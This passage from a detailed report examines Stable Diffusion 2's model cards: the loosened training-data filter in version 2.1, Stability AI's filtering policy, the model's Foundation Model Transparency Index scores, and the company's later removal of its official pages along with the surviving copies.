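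The new cut-off readmitted images that scored between 0.1 and 0.98 if they passed the other filters. These would include the beach photograph from the earlier example, but also an image that scored 0.95, which the classifier rates as almost certainly explicit. Stability AI emphasised the reduction in false positives and said the filter "still stripped out adult content". But a looser cut-off also lets through more images that really are explicit, and the company did not publish how many of either kind it readmitted.

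Loosening the filter also weakened the protection against illegal images. Most of the child abuse images that David Thiel later found in LAION-5B scored above 0.9, and any that scored between 0.9 and 0.98 could have passed the version 2.1 filter. Mostaque had presented a choice between images of children and explicit content. Version 2.1 compromised by keeping images of children and allowing somewhat more sexual material.

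The release also complicates his explanation for the lost art styles. The card describes the text encoder as fixed, so the new training did not alter it. Yet Stability AI reported that many old prompts worked again. If that report is right, the strict filter or too little training must have caused part of the loss. The encoder could still explain why names such as Rutkowski's had so little effect.

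Rombach and his co-authors did not fully update the card. The opening description gives the new cut-off of 0.98, but the section on training data still gives a score of "0.1 (conservative)". Both Hugging Face's copy for the base variant and Microsoft's copy for the 768-pixel model have this contradiction. Someone who read only the section on training data would think that version 2.1 had used only the strict filter. The base variant's card also repeats version 2.0's estimate of 200,000 GPU-hours, although version 2.1 was trained for longer.

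### Stable Diffusion 3 and the current policy

Users made a similar complaint in June 2024, when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The model handled text well but often mangled human bodies. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024) describes a user who asked for a person napping in a living room and got a monstrosity. Another user reported getting about one decent picture in 20 attempts.

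Many users again blamed the removal of explicit images from the training data. 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* reports the same view from Justin Maier, the chief executive of Civitai, a site where people share modified image models. Stability AI confirmed in its research paper on the model that it had filtered out explicit content. But 404 Media could not establish that the filter had caused the problem, and Stability AI did not respond to its request for comment.

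The evidence that a filter caused the problems is weaker than for version 2.0, where the company itself blamed the filter. The Decoder reports that Stability AI admitted the launch had fallen short in quality and licensing. Users had found more specific weaknesses, including trouble with certain poses and with words that were rare in the training data. An overly strict filter could cause such weaknesses, but so could an unfiltered dataset with few pictures of people lying down.

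In October 2024 the company released version 3.5 and admitted that the June model "didn't fully meet our standards". Its announcement, *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5*, describes changes to the architecture and training but, unlike the version 2.1 announcement, does not mention a looser filter.

Stability AI still filters its training data. In *Stable Safety*, it promises "robust filters on training data to remove unsafe images" for versions of Stable Diffusion that it develops alone. In *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, it commits to separating depictions of children from adult sexual content in training data, which makes Mostaque's argument on Discord company policy. It also commits there to adding a child safety section to its model cards.

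According to Stability AI's *Annual Integrity Transparency Report*, which covers April 2024 to April 2025, the company uses both its own and open-source classifiers to remove explicit images, and does not collect data from adult websites. It also compared part of its current training data with lists of known child abuse images and found no matches. The report gives no error rates for the classifiers and, unlike the version 2 cards, no cut-offs.

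## How transparent was the documentation, and what became of it?

In October 2023, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) compared how much ten AI companies disclose about their models. The researchers, from Stanford, MIT and Princeton, asked 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's main "foundation model", a large, general model that people can adapt to many uses. For Stability AI they chose Stable Diffusion 2, the only image generator of the ten.

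### How the index worked

The questions cover what went into building the model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. Each "yes" earns one point.

The researchers used only information that the developers themselves had made public by 15 September 2023, and the documentation had to state it or point to it explicitly. A company generally also scored the point if it openly said it did not do something, such as remove personal information from its data.

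Two researchers scored each company independently. They agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 decisions and settled the rest, about 15 per company, by discussion. The companies then had two weeks to contest their scores. Eight did, including Stability AI. On average, each of the eight disputed 8.75 scores and gained 1.25 points.

### Stable Diffusion 2's score

Stable Diffusion 2 got 47 points out of 100, ten above the average.

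| Area | Questions | Stable Diffusion 2 | Average of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the model | 32 | 16 | 7.2 |
| The model itself | 33 | 13 | 14.1 |
| Distribution and use | 35 | 18 | 15.7 |
| Total | 100 | 47 | 37 |

Almost all of the lead came from the first area, where three of the ten companies scored zero. Stability AI was slightly below average on the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and how well the developer tested it.

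Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the project's official summary, calls Stability AI "a close fourth" with 47 points, behind Meta's Llama 2 (54), Hugging Face's BLOOMZ (53) and OpenAI's GPT-4 (48). The order of Stability AI and GPT-4 means little, because the one-point gap between them is smaller than the average gain from contesting the scores.

OpenAI and Stability AI reached similar totals in different ways. OpenAI got 7 points for how it built GPT-4 but 20 for the model itself, because it published many more tests of abilities and risks. Stability AI disclosed much more about how it made its model than about how the model behaved.

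### How the points compare with the card

The table below sets some of the scores beside what the version 2.0 cards contain.

| Question | Points | What the cards contain |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of harmful data | 1 of 1 | The classifier and the cut-off |
| Size of the training data | 1 of 1 | No count of the images left after filtering |
| Carbon emissions | 1 of 1 | An estimate under a version 1 heading |
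| Description of limitations | 1 of 1 | A list, mostly from version 1 |
| Description of risks | 1 of 1 | Misuses and a warning about bias |
| Size of the model | 0 of 1 | No figure |
| Evaluation of abilities | 0 of 1 | A chart, with no scores in the text |
| Evaluation of unintentional harm | 0 of 1 | No measurements |
| Measures to reduce the model's risks | 0 of 5 | Only the data filter, which counts under building the model |

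To get the point for the filtering question, a developer only has to describe its filter. Stability AI did so, although it gave no error rate or image counts. A developer that reported doing no filtering would also have got the point.

The point for data size is more surprising, because the index requires a figure, even a rough one, for the data used to build the model. The scorers may have accepted the published size of LAION-5B, which is far larger than the part Stability AI used.

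The point for carbon emissions also looks generous, because the index's definition requires the developer to make clear whether the figure covers a single training run or other work too, and the card does not.

Bommasani and colleagues discuss a similar problem with BLOOMZ, which its developers derived from BLOOM. They call the problem "documentation transience", meaning that a developer changes a model substantially without updating the old documentation. BLOOMZ got no carbon point, even though researchers had studied BLOOM's emissions in detail. Stability AI had at least replaced the version 1 numbers, though not the heading, which may explain why it did better.

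The scorers gave a zero for model size, although the notes in the code repository state the U-Net's size. They may have wanted a figure that also included the parameters in the text encoder and the image decoder. Only Meta and Hugging Face got the point for model size.

Six of the ten developers got the point for evaluating their model's abilities. Bommasani and colleagues suggest why a company that had run tests might still miss points for evaluation: it gave too little detail for others to repeat the tests, it tested only one ability, or it did not report the results. Testing only one ability seems the most likely reason here, since the card's chart covers only the task of making pictures from captions.

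Stability AI was less unusual in missing the points on harm. Only Meta and Google got the point for evaluating unintentional harm, such as bias, and no developer got the one for evaluating deliberate misuse. Luccioni and colleagues had measured version 2's bias, but the scores were based only on what developers themselves provided, so an outside study could not count unless Stability AI pointed to it.

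The zero for reducing the model's risks is harder to excuse. Seven developers, including Amazon, which came last overall with a score of 12, got at least the point for describing such measures. Stability AI described platform checks and fine-tuning to 404 Media that December. If these already applied to Stable Diffusion 2 in September, a short description in the card might have earned the point.

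Stability AI also did not get the point for stating who may use the model. The card restricts the model to research but the licence does not, so a reader could not have found a clear answer.

None of the ten companies disclosed the copyright status of its training data. Bommasani and colleagues connect this to the lawsuits then under way, and note that Stability AI had argued that US law permits training on copyrighted works as "fair use". Artists could search LAION-5B to find out whether their pictures were in the training data, and Stability AI got two points because the public had access to that data. LAION took the dataset offline three months later, after which those points would have been hard to justify.

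### Limits of the score

The index measures disclosure rather than safety, so a company that published a test showing its model to be dangerous would get more points than one that ran no test. The scores also contain little detail. A chart without numbers gets zero, the same as no evaluation, and naming the kind of input a model accepts counts as much as testing it for harm. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no scoring can leave out useful information, but chose it because it made the scorers' decisions simpler and less subjective.

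The score of 47 covers Stability AI's policies and its API, the paid service through which programmers use the company's models, as well as the model card. At least five of the 18 points for distribution and use concern online services, so they have little to do with someone who runs the downloaded model at home. Two are for notices and disclaimers shown to users, two for the handling of user data, and one for terms of service.

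The three developers that released their weights also each got a point for disclosing how many applications used their model, because Hugging Face lists the demonstration apps on its site that use each model. Bommasani and colleagues call this a poor proxy and say they scored the question "quite generously".

The second edition of the index, in May 2024, assessed Stability AI on Stable Video Diffusion, a newer model that generates video. The company scored 58, the average that year. Its score had risen from 47, but developers could now supply information directly to the researchers, so the rise does not mean that anyone had improved the Stable Diffusion 2 card.

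Stability AI also received a point in 2023 for having a deprecation policy, which describes how a company retires old models. Only five of the ten developers had one. Two years later, users found that the official pages for Stable Diffusion 2 were gone.

### The removal

Stability AI's Hugging Face page for the main model, *stable-diffusion-2*, was still public on 10 September 2025, with 80 entries in its community section. The company's page for the smaller version 2.1 model, *stable-diffusion-2-1-base*, was still public on 26 September.

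By 14 November, users were getting "404 not found" errors for the main version 2 page and both version 2.1 pages, according to a reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *ControlNetModel.from_single_file problem*. At least one of these pages had therefore disappeared in the preceding seven weeks, and the others probably disappeared at about the same time. The pages for the base variant and the inpainting model also became unavailable.

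Stability AI may have deleted the pages or made them private. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because Hugging Face returns similar errors in both cases. Either way, the public can no longer get the weights, the card or the file history from the company's pages.

The code repository on GitHub, a site for sharing software, disappeared next. Stability AI still listed it as public in May 2024. *Stability AI Removed Stable Diffusion Repository* reports that it is gone and cites complaint 17204, from users of AUTOMATIC1111 WebUI, a popular program for running Stable Diffusion. GitHub numbers complaints and proposed code changes in one sequence. In SemanticDiff's list for that program, number 17202 dates from 14 December 2025 and number 17241 from 6 January 2026, so the complaint came between those dates. A missing repository breaks new installations at once, so the code probably disappeared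 shortly before the complaint, about a month after users noticed that the model pages were missing.

The reason for the removal is unconfirmed. *Stability AI Removed Stable Diffusion Repository* attributes it to the company's wish to consolidate its models and prepare for EU AI Act requirements due in 2026. But a language model wrote that page, which paraphrases a statement by Stability AI without quoting it.

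The explanation is plausible because version 2 was three years old, newer models had replaced it, and a company with fewer public models has less to document. The illegal images in LAION-5B would have been another reason to withdraw a model trained on part of it. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which David Thiel had recommended withdrawing, had already disappeared from its Hugging Face page. This circumstantial evidence does not establish why Stability AI withdrew version 2 when it did.

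### What stopped working

The removal affected some people who already had the files they wanted to use. In *ControlNetModel.from_single_file problem*, a user tried to convert a ControlNet, an add-on that controls features such as a figure's pose, for use with version 2. The file was on the user's computer, but the conversion failed with an error from Hugging Face.

The cause was a missing settings file. A checkpoint contains a model's weights but often not a full description of how its layers fit together. Diffusers, Hugging Face's software library for image generators, tries to identify the checkpoint's model family and download the matching description. In this case, it tried to download the description from the official version 2.1 page, which was no longer available. The suggested fix was to give Diffusers the settings file that came with the add-on.

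A course on DeepLearning.AI, an online teaching site, had a similar problem. An optional exercise used the base variant to generate pictures of damaged fruit. In *Repository Not Found for url*, a student, xzhang14, reported that the program could not find the model on Hugging Face. The course staff fixed the exercise by adding their own copy of the model.

AUTOMATIC1111 WebUI downloaded Stability AI's code during installation, so new installations failed while existing ones kept working. Its developers switched the installer to a copy of the code in another GitHub account.

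All three problems had simple solutions because someone still had the files. The licence helps here because it gives people who keep to its terms an irrevocable right to redistribute the model, even if Stability AI closes its own pages.

### The surviving copies

The text of the cards survives in several places, mostly for version 2.1. In March 2026, Microsoft's catalogue still listed the 768-pixel version 2.1 model, with the training description and the sentence restricting the model to research. Hugging Face still hosted its conversion of the smaller 2.1 model for Apple hardware in July 2026. A user's re-upload, *stable diffusion 2 1 base*, was online in September 2026 and reproduced the original card, including the licence and the suggested citation.

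Some people also wanted the model itself back. In another Hugging Face forum thread, *Stable Diffusion 2.1*, a user praised the model's "unique aesthetic" and found newer versions too polished. The user asked for a "clean, unfiltered version" close to the original release, although that release was trained mostly on strictly filtered images. Another user offered to pay for hosting. A volunteer then set up a working online version, which needs a graphics processor to run at a useful speed.

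Copies of the model are less useful to researchers than the original upload. Anyone who wants to repeat the tests by Luccioni and colleagues or Wu and colleagues now has to get the weights from a third party. Researchers who kept the original files can check a copy by comparing digital fingerprints, but others have to trust the person who uploaded it. A re-upload may also lack the original page's history, which for the base variant included a change labelled "disable safety checker".

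Links to the official card no longer work, and this loss is more serious because the card's recommended citation is a conference paper, *High-Resolution Image Synthesis With Latent Diffusion Models*, by Rombach and colleagues. The paper explains the general method, but it dates from June 2022, five months before the release of version 2, so it cannot document that version's filter or training steps.

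The copies also repeat the card's mistakes, including the version 1 heading on the emissions table and the conflicting cut-offs for version 2.1. Stability AI could have corrected these on its official pages. Now each host would have to correct its own copy, and readers have no official version to check the copies against.
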